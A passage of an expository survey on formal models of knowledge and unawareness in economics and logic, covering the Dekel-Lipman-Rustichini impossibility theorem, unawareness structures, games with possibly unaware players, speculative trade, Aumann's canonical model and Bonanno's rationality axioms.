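| Impossible worlds, only incomplete or incoherent | Yes | Yes | No |
| Awareness sets, any formulas | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Awareness fixed by vocabulary | Only if it mentions something new to her | Only if she is unaware of q | No |

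## Whether sets can represent unawareness, 1994 to 2026

An awareness set lists the formulas a person has in mind, so it can describe a diner who has never thought about her own face. Economists write almost all their models in events, so they wanted to describe her with events alone. Possibility sets that do not form a partition seemed a promising way to do this. In Geanakoplos's ozone example, a scientist who sees no gamma rays does not know that the ozone layer is disintegrating, and she does not know that she does not know it. In 1994 the economists Salvatore Modica and Aldo Rustichini defined unawareness as this double ignorance.

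For a single player, write K(E) for the event that she knows E, ¬E for the states outside E, and U(E) for the event that she is unaware of E. The definition is then

U(E) = ¬K(E) ∩ ¬K¬K(E)

A player is unaware of an event E if she does not know E and does not know that she does not know it. A woman who wonders whether it is raining in Lima is ignorant but not unaware, because she knows that she does not know. *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) contrasts this with a man who plans a house and never foresees that city regulations might forbid the driveway he wants. He does not know that they forbid it, and it would be absurd to say that he knows he does not know. If a player's possibility sets form a partition, she always knows when she does not know an event, so U(E), the set of states where she is unaware of E, is always empty. The definition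 therefore needs possibility sets that do not form a partition.

Modica and Rustichini also assumed symmetry, which means that a person is unaware of an event exactly when she is unaware of its negation. Together with two of Geanakoplos's conditions, that whatever she knows is true and that she knows what she knows, symmetry makes U(E) empty again. She can never know U(E), because she would then know ¬K(E), while U(E) would be true and so she would not know ¬K(E). Since K(U(E)) is empty, its complement is the whole space, which she always knows, so by definition she is aware of U(E) at every state. By symmetry she is also aware of its negation, "I am aware of E", at every state, so she either knows this negation or knows that she does not know it. But whenever she is aware of E she knows that she is, so she fails to know the negation exactly when U(E) holds. The second case would therefore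 require her to know U(E), which is impossible. So she knows at every state that she is aware of E, and U(E) is empty.

Dekel and colleagues agreed with the negative conclusion but found both the definition and the appeal to symmetry unconvincing. In their story, Sherlock Holmes notices that the dog did not bark and the cat did not howl. A human intruder (state a) would have made the dog bark, and a canine intruder (state b) would have made the cat howl, so Holmes concludes that nobody came (state c). Watson draws no conclusion from the silence. His possibility sets are P(a) = {a}, P(b) = {b} and P(c) = {a, b, c}.

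At c, Watson is unaware of both {a} and {a, b}, "there was an intruder", by the 1994 definition. But he is aware of {c}, the negation of {a, b}, so symmetry fails. Dekel and colleagues blame the definition, because at c Watson does know that he does not know that he does not know {a, b}. If unawareness requires that he not know an event, not know that he does not know it, and so on without end, he is aware of both {a, b} and {c}, and symmetry holds. A worse problem remains under this stricter definition, because U({a}) = {c} and Watson is never unaware of {c}. At c he is therefore unaware of the human intruder but aware of the event "Watson is unaware of the human intruder". This is a problem because a person may suspect that something has escaped him, but he cannot have in mind exactly what it is.

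### The impossibility theorem

Dekel and colleagues then stopped looking for a definition and asked what any notion of unawareness should satisfy. They let U be any function from events to events that meets three conditions for every event E:

- **Plausibility:** U(E) ⊆ ¬K(E) ∩ ¬K¬K(E). If she is unaware of E, she does not know E and does not know that she does not know it.
- **KU introspection:** K(U(E)) = ∅. She never knows that she is unaware of E.
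- **AU introspection:** U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)). If she is unaware of E, she is unaware of being unaware of it.

Plausibility keeps half of the 1994 definition, as a requirement that unawareness must meet but that may not be sufficient for it. It concerns possibilities that a person fails to foresee, as a doctor fifty years earlier failed to foresee AIDS. Had someone asked that doctor what AIDS was, she would have known that she did not know. KU introspection says that a person never knows that she is unaware of a particular event E. If she knew this, she would be unaware of E, because knowledge is accurate. But knowing it would also bring E to mind and make her aware of it, which is a contradiction.

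The proof takes three steps.

1. U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)), by AU introspection.
2. U(U(E)) ⊆ ¬K¬K(U(E)), by plausibility applied to the event U(E).
3. K(U(E)) = ∅, by KU introspection, so ¬K(U(E)) is the whole space Ω, and the right-hand side of step 2 is ¬K(Ω).

It follows that U(E) ⊆ ¬K(Ω), so a player who is unaware of any event does not know Ω, the whole space. If she always knows Ω, a property logicians call necessitation, then U(E) is empty for every E and she is never unaware of any event.

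A variant replaces necessitation with monotonicity, the assumption that a player who knows an event knows every larger event. Then K(F) ⊆ K(Ω) for every F, so U(E) ⊆ ¬K(F), which means that a player who is unaware of an event knows nothing. Possibility sets always satisfy both necessitation and monotonicity, whether or not they form a partition, so they cannot represent a player who overlooks one possibility but has ordinary knowledge about others.

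Neighbourhood models, which list the events an agent knows, can avoid both properties. Dekel and colleagues adjust Watson's case so that at c he knows only the event {a, c}. They also stipulate that at c he is unaware of {c} and {a, b} and aware of every other event. All three conditions hold, even though he knows one event and is unaware of others.

This example has a different flaw. At c Watson is aware of {a}, the human intruder, but he does not know Ω. The sentence "if there was a human intruder, there was a human intruder" is true at every state, so its event is Ω. Anyone aware of the possibility of a human intruder surely knows that this sentence is true. Dekel and colleagues therefore add weak necessitation, ¬U(E) ⊆ K(Ω), so that a player aware of any event knows Ω. Equivalently, ¬K(Ω) ⊆ U(F) for every F. Since U(E) ⊆ ¬K(Ω), U(E) ⊆ U(F) for all E and F. A player who is unaware of any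 one event is therefore unaware of every event, and by plausibility she knows none of them.

The second theorem depends on treating equivalent sentences as the same event. "If p then p" and "if q then q" are both true in every state, so a single state space does not distinguish them. A player who is aware of p but has never thought of q should know the sentence about p. Whether she knows the one about q is a hard question, which Dekel and colleagues deliberately leave open. But in a single state space, she must know both sentences or neither.

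### What a model can give up

Dekel and colleagues identify two assumptions behind the standard model. The first is that all states are real, meaning that every statement is either true or false at each state and obvious tautologies are true at all of them. The second, event sufficiency, extends closure under equivalence to awareness. If two statements are true at the same states, a player knows one exactly when she knows the other and is unaware of one exactly when she is unaware of the other.

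Awareness sets give up event sufficiency. A diner with only p in her vocabulary explicitly knows p ∨ ¬p but does not explicitly know q ∨ ¬q, although both formulas are true in every state. Dekel and colleagues thought it at least as natural to give up real states, because states in the standard model describe the ways the world might be both for the theorist and for the player. If the player has never thought of q, then q should be neither true nor false in the states she has in mind.

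They illustrate this with one real state and one subjective state, which is the only one the player considers possible. She knows a statement if it is true at the subjective state, does not know it if it is false there, and is unaware of it if it is neither. When she is unaware of a statement, it is true at the real state that she does not know it, but at the subjective state it is neither true nor false that she knows it. The example satisfies versions of all three conditions. It loosely follows a second model by Modica and Rustichini, published in 1999, which handles one player. *Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2004) extended the approach to several players with what economists now call unawareness structures.

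Others have defended a single state space. In *On the state-space model of unawareness*, Rathke (2023) points out that the knowledge of a player with non-trivial unawareness violates necessitation. He concludes that necessitation cannot count as evidence against the standard model, and proposes a revised version that allows unawareness. But the second theorem does not use full necessitation. If a single-space model keeps the three conditions and a player in it is unaware of some events but not all, then she can be aware of an event without knowing Ω, which is hard to accept if Ω stands for "if p then p".

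*Standard State Space Models of Unawareness* (2016) challenges the theorem's interpretation. It distinguishes three notions of awareness and accepts that standard state spaces may be inadequate for one of them, but finds no reason to think so for the other two. Because the theorem's proof is valid, a standard model of either of those two must violate at least one of the theorem's conditions, so the disagreement is about which conditions should define unawareness. Christian Ewerhart's 2001 model, for example, keeps a standard structure, but a player who is unaware of an event believes that it does not happen. Heifetz and colleagues consider this belief incompatible with the other formal approaches.

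| Model | What it gives up |
|---|---|
| Watson's possibility sets | Being unaware of one's own unawareness |
| Watson's adjusted list of known events | Necessitation, monotonicity and weak necessitation |
| Rathke's single state space | Necessitation in its usual form |
| Awareness sets | Event sufficiency |
| Unawareness structures | Real states |

### One state space for each vocabulary

An unawareness structure contains several separate state spaces, ordered by how much their states can describe. Heifetz and colleagues require the order to be a complete lattice. This means that any collection of spaces has a least expressive space among those at least as expressive as all of them, and a most expressive space among those no more expressive than any of them. Each state projects to one state in every less expressive space, and the projected state gives the same description with some details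 missing.

For the two diners, let p again be "diner 2 has sauce on her face" and q be "diner 1 has sauce on her face". There are four spaces:

- The space for p and q contains the original states w1 to w4.
- The space for p contains s, where diner 2 is messy, and s′, where she is clean.
- The space for q contains t, where diner 1 is messy, and t′, where she is clean.
- The space for the empty vocabulary contains a single state o, which describes neither face.

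The state w1 projects to s, to t and to o.

An event consists of some states in one space, its base space, and every state in a richer space that projects to one of them. The event "p" consists of s in its base space and of w1 and w2, which project to s. Its negation consists of the other states in the same base space and every state that projects to one of them, so it contains s′, w3 and w4. The states t, t′ and o belong to neither event, because their vocabulary does not include p. "And" is still intersection, and "φ or ψ" still means "not (not-φ and not-ψ)", using the new negation.

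| Statement | Base space | States in the event |
|---|---|---|
| p | p | s, w1, w2 |
| ¬¬p | p | s, w1, w2 |
| p ∨ ¬p | p | s, s′, w1, w2, w3, w4 |
| q ∨ ¬q | q | t, t′, w1, w2, w3, w4 |
| p ∧ ¬p | p | none |
| q ∧ ¬q | q | none |
| (p ∧ q) ∨ (p ∧ ¬q) | p and q | w1, w2 |

The two tautologies now have different events, while p and ¬¬p still have the same event. The long formula from the earlier sections has a different event from p because s belongs only to the event for p. The events for the two contradictions contain no states, so they would be equal as plain sets. Heifetz and colleagues therefore label each empty event with its base space, so that each vocabulary has its own.

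Suppose diner 1 sees diner 2's face and has never thought about her own. At w1 and w2 she considers only s possible, and at w3 and w4 only s′. Knowledge is defined as usual. (If she knows an event at no state, the event that she knows it is the empty event with the same base space as the original.) At w1 she therefore knows p and p ∨ ¬p. She does not know q ∨ ¬q or the long formula, because s belongs to neither event. She also does not know p ∨ q, even though p implies it in ordinary logic.

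To complete her possibility sets, we assume that at s she considers only s possible, at s′ only s′, and at t, t′ and o only o. These sets satisfy the general requirements. All the states she considers possible at a given state lie in one space, which is no richer than the space of the true state. The true state's projection to that space is one of them, and at each of them she would consider the same states possible. Further conditions ensure that moving to a poorer description never gives her new knowledge and removes only knowledge that the poorer vocabulary cannot express.

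With the new negation, Heifetz and colleagues can use the 1994 definition of unawareness. Diner 1 never knows q, so K(q) is the empty event tagged q. Its negation is q ∨ ¬q, which she does not know either, so U(q) consists of all six states in which q can be expressed. The impossibility proof now fails because step 3 requires ¬K(U(q)) to be the whole space, but it is only q ∨ ¬q. It follows only that a player unaware of q does not know "q or not q". She still knows the union of all nine states, so necessitation holds for that union. Monotonicity also holds. Heifetz and colleagues prove the three 1998 conditions, symmetry, and a form of weak necessitation in which a player is aware of an event exactly when she knows the tautology in its vocabulary.

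With several players, the poorer spaces must also describe what the others think. At w1 diner 1 has only s in mind, so any view she has of diner 2's knowledge must come from diner 2's possibility set at s. The 1999 model has only one player, so it leaves out some of the poorer states needed for this. In 2003 Jing Li independently developed a related model in which a player's awareness consists of the questions she has in mind. According to Heifetz and colleagues, its version for several players has the unwanted consequence that a player who is certain of the answers to all the basic questions she is aware of must also know which basic questions everyone else is aware of. In an unawareness structure, she can be certain of those answers but unsure what her opponent has thought of.

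### How much syntax the tags bring back

Heifetz and colleagues deliberately avoided formulas, because they thought the explicit logical syntax of earlier models limited the number of people who could apply them and because they wanted an equivalent of Aumann's partition model for unawareness. Their definition uses abstract sets as spaces, and vocabularies appear only in remarks about the intended interpretation. An event needs a label naming its base space only if it is empty. Otherwise, the base space is the poorest space that contains any of the event's states.

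Still, the spaces behave like vocabularies, and Belardinelli and Schipper label each one with a set of basic statements. Halpern thinks a model built from sets could match formulas only by putting the syntax into its states. The lattice does part of this by recording, for each state, which basic statements that state can describe. But it does not record how a formula combines those statements, so it cannot distinguish p from ¬¬p. It also cannot represent the length of a sentence or distinguish a short proof from a long one.

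The tags therefore restore the vocabulary of formulas but not their grammar. *Unawareness of Theorems* also uses several state spaces without formulas, to isolate the mistakes of people who are unaware of a theorem but otherwise rational.

### Translations into awareness sets

The lattice represents unawareness through vocabulary, so unawareness structures should match awareness sets determined by vocabulary. Halpern and Leandro Rêgo in 2008, and Belardinelli and Rasmus Rendsvig in 2022, showed that the two match for awareness and explicit knowledge. Belardinelli and Schipper extended the match to implicit knowledge, which the lattice originally lacked.

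To turn an awareness model into a lattice, they make a version of the model for each subset of the basic statements and connect the versions by projections. The player's partition describes her implicit knowledge. Projecting her cell at the true state to the space for her vocabulary gives the states she considers possible. To turn a lattice into an awareness model, they keep only the richest space. The awareness set at each state then consists of all the formulas in the vocabulary of the space that contains the states she considers possible. Every formula about awareness, implicit knowledge or explicit knowledge keeps its truth value wherever the vocabulary can express it. The result covers only models with partitions, vocabulary-based awareness, and the same awareness throughout each cell, so awareness sets that distinguish p from ¬¬p have no counterpart in a lattice.

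The translation is also relevant to the economists' worry that nobody can observe implicit knowledge. Diner 1 considers only s possible at w1, but her implicit cell there could be {w1, w2} or {w1}. If it is {w1, w2}, she has no hidden information about her own face. If it is {w1}, she implicitly knows that her face is messy without having thought about it. Both cells project to {s}, so her explicit knowledge is the same.

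However, she cannot have the cell {w1, w2} when diner 2 is messy and separate cells {w3} and {w4} when diner 2 is clean. Both w1 and w3 project to t in the space for q, but her cell at w1 projects to {t, t′} and her cell at w3 projects to {t}. Her implicit knowledge at t would therefore have to be given by two different sets.

Unawareness itself may be easier to observe. In the conversation that Belardinelli and Schipper imagine, the economist proposes offering someone a choice among contracts that differ only in what they pay if some event occurs or if it does not. If neither difference affects her choice, the economist argues, she must be unaware of the event. The computer scientist replies that this seems to assume implicit knowledge cannot influence choices. The economist later concedes the point, when a psychologist joins in and describes research on unconscious bias.

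*A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability* (2025) suggests another way to connect the approaches. Its logic groups worlds using an equivalence relation that depends on awareness, and the paper treats the resulting partitions as an alternative to a separate space for each vocabulary. In the diners' case, grouping w1 with w2 and w3 with w4 gives two classes that serve the same purpose as s and s′.

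### A player who may have missed a move

A player can be unaware of some of the moves available in a game. *Extensive Games with Possibly Unaware Players* (Halpern and Rêgo, 2007) begins with a game in which player A can end the game by moving down or give player B a turn by moving across. B then chooses down or across.

| Moves | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| A down | 1 | 1 |
| A across, B down | 2 | 3 |
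| A across, B across | 0 | 2 |

If both players know the whole game, there is a Nash equilibrium in which A moves across and B moves down. If A has never thought of B's move down, she expects 0 from moving across and therefore moves down. She would play differently if she knew B's strategy, but she cannot consider that strategy, so the usual definition of equilibrium does not fit.

Now suppose that A and B are both aware of every move, but A thinks there is a probability p that B has overlooked his move down. (Here p is a number and no longer a statement about sauce.) If B is aware of the move, he takes it, since 3 is more than 2. If he is unaware of it, he can only move across. A's expected payoff from moving across is therefore

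(1 − p) × 2 + p × 0 = 2 − 2p

A gets 1 from moving down, so she moves across when p is below 1/2, moves down when p is above 1/2, and is indifferent when p is 1/2. When p is above 1/2, both players get 1, although A could have had 2 and B 3. A's doubt about B's awareness is enough to cause this loss, even though neither player has overlooked anything. B would gain by mentioning his move before A chose.

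Another equilibrium exists for every p. In it, A moves down because she expects B to move across whether or not he is aware of the alternative. Because A moves down, B loses nothing by planning to move across. But if A moved across, an aware B would do better to move down, so this equilibrium depends on a plan that he would have no reason to carry out.

Halpern and Rêgo model the situation with a set of game trees, one of which is the theorist's. In A's tree, a chance move first decides whether B is aware of the move down, and in the unaware B's tree that move is missing. For every point at which a player moves, the model specifies which tree that player believes is the actual game. A player has a separate strategy for each tree she might believe in, because someone who does not know that she has missed a move cannot plan for discovering it. In a generalized Nash equilibrium, each of these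 strategies is a best response within its own tree.

They prove that such an equilibrium exists by joining the trees into one standard game. A chance move selects a tree, and each pair of a player and a tree she may believe is the game being played becomes a separate player. The Nash equilibria of this game correspond exactly to the generalized equilibria of the original. Once the modeller has specified everyone's subjective trees, she can find the equilibria with standard game theory and without formulas. Yossi Feinberg had instead defined equilibrium with unaware players syntactically, by describing what each player is aware of, what she is aware of others being aware of, and so on.

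Halpern and Rêgo also consider players who suspect they have missed something. A player who believes that her opponent has a move she cannot describe includes a "virtual" move in her tree and estimates the payoffs that follow it. In the first game, A may be unaware of B's move down but expect him to make some unknown move. She will then move across if she estimates that the unknown move is worth more than 1 to her. A country that fears an unknown enemy weapon may seek peace for a similar reason. Chess programs do much the same when they stop searching at some depth and evaluate the position reached.

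### Trade between people who overlook different things

Unawareness can also make both sides of a sale expect to profit. Schipper's *Unawareness* (2014) gives numbers for an example from the 2004 paper. A firm is worth $100 a share. The owner is aware of a possible lawsuit that would reduce this value by $20, but not of a possible innovation that would raise it by $20. The buyer is aware of the innovation but not the lawsuit. The owner knows that the buyer is unaware of the lawsuit, and the buyer knows that the owner is unaware of the innovation.

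Suppose the lawsuit and the innovation are independent, each has probability 1/2, and the price is $100. The owner values a share at $90 and the buyer values it at $110, so each expects to gain $10 from trading. The owner thinks that the buyer is aware of neither possibility, values the share at $100, and is indifferent. The buyer thinks the same about the owner. Both therefore strictly prefer to trade, and it is common belief that both are willing to. This cannot happen in a standard model with a common prior, because there common belief in willingness to trade implies that both are indifferent.

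Unlike the bettors in Geanakoplos's examples, both reason correctly from the information they have, but each one's vocabulary leaves out something relevant. An awareness model can represent the same example with four states and two awareness sets, but Schipper points out that the buyer could not use it, because she would learn about the lawsuit by reading it. In the lattice, the spaces that leave out the lawsuit form a smaller model that she could use.

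Arbitrarily small transaction costs rule out such speculation, however, as Meier and Schipper (2014) state in *Speculative Trade under Unawareness*. Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2013), in *Unawareness, beliefs, and speculative trade*, extend Aumann's agreement theorem to unaware players and prove that with a common prior there cannot be common belief that both sides strictly prefer to trade. In the example, each side believes the other is indifferent, so there is no common belief in strict preference. If each has to pay $1 to complete the sale, each still expects to gain $9 but believes the other would lose $1 and refuse. It is then no longer common belief that they are willing to trade.

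Their paper extends the theorem to infinite state spaces, under some technical conditions and with a common prior that gives positive probability to every belief a player can have. Then, if x₁ < x₂, there is no state at which it is common belief that player 1 expects an asset to be worth at most x₁ and player 2 expects it to be worth at least x₂. In the example, it is common belief that the owner's estimate is at most $100 and the buyer's is at least $100, but this would not hold if the two $100 bounds were replaced by any x₁ < x₂.

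The proof starts with a poorest space in which there could be common belief in such a gap. If a player's beliefs at a state with this common belief concerned a still poorer space, the common belief would also exist there, contradicting the choice of space. The players' beliefs therefore all concern the same space, where the standard argument against speculation applies. Meier and Schipper assume that a poorest space of this kind always exists. Without this assumption, player 1 might think that player 2 is less aware, and that player 2 thinks player 1 is less aware still, and so on forever.

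Simon Grant and John Quiggin doubt the example for a different reason. People have discovered before that they had overlooked things, and they see others overlook things now. They should therefore suspect that they are missing something too, which may make them reluctant to trade even when trading costs nothing.

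## What each approach can express, 1999 to 2022

Unawareness structures match awareness sets only when vocabulary determines what a player is aware of. If players are aware of everything and reason by standard logic, sets and formulas match much more closely. Aumann compared the two approaches in *Interactive Epistemology I: Knowledge* (1999) and concluded that they are "in a sense equivalent". He argued for this by building a state space out of formulas.

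### Aumann's canonical model

States can be built from formulas, given some basic statements, some players and the standard axioms for partitions: players know only truths, know what they know and what they do not know, and draw every logical conclusion. A list of formulas is consistent if no contradiction follows from it, and complete if it contains, for every formula of the language, either that formula or its negation. Each consistent and complete list becomes one state. A basic statement is true at a state if it is on the list. At list α, player i considers list β possible if β contains every formula φ for which α contains Kᵢφ, so that everything she knows at α is true at β. Under these axioms, this relation divides the lists into cells.

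Logicians call the result the canonical model. A formula is true at a state, by the ordinary rules for "not", "and" and Kᵢ, exactly when it is on that state's list. The proof is by induction on the formula, and the hard case is Kᵢφ. If Kᵢφ is on α, then by definition φ is on every list that player i considers possible. If Kᵢφ is not on α, then the formulas she knows at α do not imply φ, since otherwise she would also know φ. Those formulas are therefore consistent with ¬φ. Together with ¬φ, they can be extended to a complete list by going through all the formulas of the language in order and adding each one or its negation. She considers this list possible, and φ is false there.

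Any formula the axioms cannot prove is therefore false at some state of the canonical model, so the axioms prove exactly the formulas that are true at every state of every partition model. Conversely, the formulas true at any state of a partition model form a complete list, so that state has a counterpart in the canonical model. A theorist can start with either sets or formulas and construct the other.

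The match covers only what the language can express. If the diners' language contains only p, then w1 and w2, which differ only in whether diner 1 is messy, yield the same list and become one state.

A more serious limit is that every list obeys standard logic. The axioms prove that diner 1 knows p exactly when she knows (p ∧ q) ∨ (p ∧ ¬q), so in every list she knows both or neither. Aumann's result shows that sets can replace formulas that obey the standard axioms. It does not cover models that drop those axioms to describe a player who misses an equivalence, such as models with awareness sets or impossible worlds.

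The canonical model also becomes very large once there is more than one player. With one player and one basic statement, p, it has four states, because p is true or false and the player either knows which or does not. With two players it has uncountably many. The argument for this uses an endless series of questions, numbered from 0. Question 0 is whether p is true, question 1 is whether player 1 knows the answer to question 0, question 2 is whether player 2 knows the answer to question 1, and so on, with the players alternating.

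Every infinite sequence of yes and no answers is consistent. The proof takes all such sequences as states. Player 1 knows the answers to all the odd-numbered questions, and she knows the answer to an even-numbered question exactly when the answer to the next question is yes. The same rule applies to player 2 with odd and even swapped. These rules define a partition for each player, and at every state each question has the answer that the sequence gives it. Different sequences therefore yield different lists of formulas, and Georg Cantor's diagonal argument shows that there are uncountably many sequences.

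Halpern considers this model useful for some constructions but far too complicated for describing a simple situation. He recommends finite models instead. If a formula is true at some state of some model, it is also true at some state of a finite one, because a formula has only finitely many parts and a theorist can merge states in which the same parts are true. For example, "player 1 knows that p, and player 2 does not know that player 1 knows it" needs only two states, one where p is true and one where it is false. Player 1 can tell the two states apart, but player 2 cannot.

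Finite models suffice for any single formula but not for every complete list. With one basic statement and two players, there are uncountably many complete lists. There are only countably many finite models, if models that differ only in the names of their states count as the same. Each has finitely many states, so together they can realise only countably many lists.

### Properties that finite formulas cannot state

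Halpern (1999), in *Set-Theoretic Completeness for Epistemic and Conditional Logic*, made the case for working with sets directly. Part of it rests on the fact that a formula can join only finitely many statements, while a theorist can intersect infinitely many events. Suppose a player's knowledge comes from the set of states she considers possible. That set lies inside each of the events E₁, E₂, E₃, … exactly when it lies inside their intersection. So, for any number of events,

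K(E₁) ∩ K(E₂) ∩ K(E₃) ∩ … = K(E₁ ∩ E₂ ∩ E₃ ∩ …)

Formulas of the usual kind can state this for two events, and so for any finite number, but not for infinitely many.

This makes no difference when a partition represents the player's knowledge. Halpern proves, without any assumption about possible states, that the infinite property holds for an operator K on events if K is monotonic, the player knows only true events, and she knows when she does not know an event. The proof uses self-evident events, which the player knows whenever they occur.

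1. If E is self-evident, so is its complement. Since K(E) = E, the complement of E is ¬K(E), and she knows ¬K(E) whenever it occurs.
2. Any union of self-evident events is self-evident, even an infinite one. Whenever one of the events occurs she knows it, so by monotonicity she knows the union.
3. Any intersection of self-evident events is self-evident, because it is the complement of the union of their complements.
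4. Each K(Eⱼ) is self-evident, as the complement of the self-evident event ¬K(Eⱼ). By step 3, she therefore knows the intersection of all the K(Eⱼ) whenever it occurs. This intersection lies inside the intersection of all the Eⱼ, so by monotonicity she knows that too.

Monotonicity alone gives the other direction, because a player who knows the intersection of the events knows each of them.

If the player can be ignorant of her own ignorance, the proof no longer works and the property can fail. Let the states be the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, and suppose the player knows an event exactly when it occurs and leaves out only finitely many states. She knows only truths, she knows what she knows, and if she knows two events she knows their intersection. At state 1 she knows that the state is not 2, not 3, and so on. Only state 1 fits everything she knows, but she does not know that the state is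 1, because the event {1} leaves out infinitely many states.

Halpern has a similar example for beliefs that may be false. At every state, the player believes any event that leaves out only finitely many states. She has full insight into her own beliefs. She believes of each state that it is not the true one, but she does not believe the contradiction that there is no true state.

No choice of possible states can produce either operator. In the first example, the set of states she considers possible at 1 would have to be the intersection of all the events she knows there. That intersection is {1}, so she would know {1}, but under the operator she does not. Halpern proves that possible states can produce an operator exactly when it has the infinite property. A theorist who begins with axioms for K and gives up partitions must therefore add this property as an axiom. The usual formulas cannot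 express it, and logicians' axioms are complete without it.

This result has limited practical importance. The finite version is enough in a finite state space, and models like Geanakoplos's, which begin with possible states, have the infinite property automatically. Probability theory depends more heavily on infinite operations. Its standard axioms require the probability of a union of disjoint events to equal the sum of their probabilities, even for an infinite sequence of them. The usual propositional logics of probability can express this only for finitely many events.

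A defender of formulas can answer by allowing infinitely long ones. Halpern accepts that this would work, so he also gives an example that needs only finite unions and intersections. The example comes from the logic of conditionals such as "if she had gone out, she would have arrived by bus". In the set version, "if H were the case, E would be" is true at a state w when all the states in H closest to w are also in E. Several states in H may be closest, and some pairs of states may not be comparable in closeness.

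Suppose diner 1 stayed at home, and let H be the event that she goes out, which contains four states. In x she arrives by bus, and in x′ a storm stops her bus. In y she arrives by bicycle, and in y′ a storm stops her on her bicycle. State x is closer to the actual state than x′, and y is closer than y′, but neither bus state is comparable with either bicycle state. The closest states in H are therefore x and y, so if she had gone out, she would have arrived by bus or by bicycle.

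We can split H into the bus trips {x, x′} and the bicycle trips {y, y′}. She would have arrived by bus if the first event had occurred, and by bicycle if the second had. Halpern proves that in a finite state space with an ordering by closeness, whenever "if H, then E₁ or E₂" is true, H is the union of two events H₁ and H₂ such that "if H₁, then E₁" and "if H₂, then E₂" are true.

This property has no counterpart in the logic of conditional formulas. It requires that some way of splitting H exists, and a formula of this logic cannot range over all the ways of splitting an event. The language may also lack formulas for the two halves. In the example, any suitable split must separate x′ from y′, because once y is gone, nothing in H is closer than y′. A language that describes both storms only as "she goes out and does not arrive" has no formula for either half. Adding "she travels by bus" would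 provide those formulas in this example, but the general property still could not be written as an axiom.

Sets also make some axioms and proofs shorter. The assumption that every event which occurs somewhere has a closest instance can be stated for events as the condition that if H is not empty, then "if H were the case, the impossible would be" is true nowhere. Stating it in formulas takes two axioms about what is necessary and what is possible, together with an argument that follows chains of conditionals from state to state. To prove that axioms are complete, a theorist working with sets can take any state space and any operator satisfying the axioms, define the possible states at ω as the intersection of all the events the player knows there, and check that this gives back the same operator. A logician first has to construct a canonical model and prove that its lists agree with the truth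 of every formula.

### Rationality defined once for all models

Halpern's 1999 paper also shows how to turn axioms about sets into a formal language by giving each subset of a fixed finite state space its own symbol. Every event then has a name, but the names apply only to that state space, which makes it harder to compare models. In his later note, Halpern observes that "player 1 is rational" can pick out different sets in two models with the same states, and that nothing in the sets themselves shows the correspondence, which a formula can express.

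A game in the economist Giacomo Bonanno's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2012) illustrates the point. Player 1 chooses a row, player 2 chooses a column, and each cell lists player 1's payoff first.

| | h | g | f | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 0 | 4, 1 | 4, 4 | 6, 3 |
| B | 5, 1 | 0, 2 | 6, 3 | 5, 4 |
| C | 4, 0 | 6, 1 | 3, 2 | 5, 0 |
| D | 6, 1 | 3, 3 | 2, 3 | 2, 0 |

Player 1 chooses B at two states, and player 2 chooses e at the first and f at the second. If player 1 can tell the states apart, B is a mistake at the first, because she knows that A would give her 6 instead of 5. B is her best choice at the second, so the event that she is rational contains only that state. If she cannot tell the states apart, she considers f possible at both. Because B gives her the most against f, she does not believe that any other row would do better, and the event contains both states.

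Bonanno captures both cases with one formula. He adds basic statements for each choice and for comparisons between choices. The statement t ≻ᵢ s means that t would pay player i more than s against what the other player actually chooses at that state. Write Belᵢ for "player i believes that". His axiom for rationality is

s → ¬Belᵢ(t ≻ᵢ s)

for every pair of different choices s and t. If player i chooses s, she does not believe that t would be better. The axiom mentions neither a state space nor a partition, and it needs no probabilities.

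Now suppose this axiom is true for both players at every state of some model of the game. We can work out what they may choose:

- Column g pays player 2 more than h in every row, so he always believes that g is better than h, and he never chooses h.
- With h gone from every state, player 1 always believes that C is better than D, and she never chooses D.
- With D gone, f always pays player 2 more than g, so he never chooses g.
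- With g gone, A always pays player 1 more than C, so she never chooses C.

Rows A and B and columns e and f survive, and no further deletion is possible. Bonanno proves more generally that in any model where the axiom is true throughout, players choose only strategies that survive this repeated deletion, and that every game has such a model in which all the surviving combinations occur.

Each deletion depends on what a player believes about the other's choices, as well as on the players' rationality. The axiom has no symbol for common belief, but it is true at every state. It is therefore true at every state that anyone considers possible, at every state considered possible from those states, and so on. This means the players commonly believe that they are both rational.

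If the axiom fails at even a remote state, a player may choose something that the deletion rules out. Suppose the players choose as follows, and each player can tell two states apart only if they are in different cells.

| State | Choices | Player 1's cell | Player 2's cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | B, e | w1 | w1, w2 |
| w2 | A, e | w2, w3 | w1, w2 |
| w3 | A, g | w2, w3 | w3, w4 |
| w4 | D, g | w4, w5 | w3, w4 |
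| w5 | D, h | w4, w5 | w5 |

Only w1 and w5 contain an irrational choice. At w1, player 1 knows that the column is e and should have chosen A, and at w5, player 2 knows that the row is D and should not have chosen h. At w3, both players are rational, and both believe that both are rational. Player 2 still chooses g, which he can defend because he considers it possible that the row is D, and g and f give him the same payoff against D. Player 1 does not believe that player 2 believes they are both rational, because she considers w2 possible, and at w2 he cannot rule out w1.

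A definition written as a formula also lets a theorist compare notions of rationality before choosing a game. Under Bonanno's stronger axiom, a player i who chooses s does not both believe that t is at least as good as s and consider it possible that t is better. He derives the weaker axiom from it in a few lines of logic that hold for all games. When players can only know truths, the stronger axiom can change the predictions considerably. In the following game, no row or column gives a strictly higher payoff than another in every case, so the weaker axiom permits all nine combinations.

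| | d | e | f |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 1 | 0, 1 | 2, 1 |
| B | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| C | 1, 4 | 1, 3 | 0, 3 |

Under the stronger axiom, player 2 cannot choose e when the row is B. He considers B possible because it is the actual row, and f gives him a higher payoff than e against B and never a lower one against the other rows. Similarly, player 1 cannot choose C when the column is f, because B gives her a higher payoff against f and never a lower one against the other columns. She also cannot choose B, because she would then know that the column is not e, and A is better against both other columns. If player 2 chooses e, he knows that the row is not B, so d is never worse for him and is better against C. He therefore cannot choose e when the row is C. C is then possible only with d, but player 1 would know that the column is d and prefer A. Only the three combinations with row A remain.

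A proof can cover all models at once without using formulas. Bonanno, for example, also proves his first result with events. In every model, at any state where the players commonly believe that they are rational, their choices survive the deletion, and every surviving combination of choices occurs at such a state in some model. The set-based proof uses the same rule in each model to identify the event "everyone is rational", as the formula does, but Bonanno states the rule in mathematical English instead of a formal language.

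### How the choice of language affects a result

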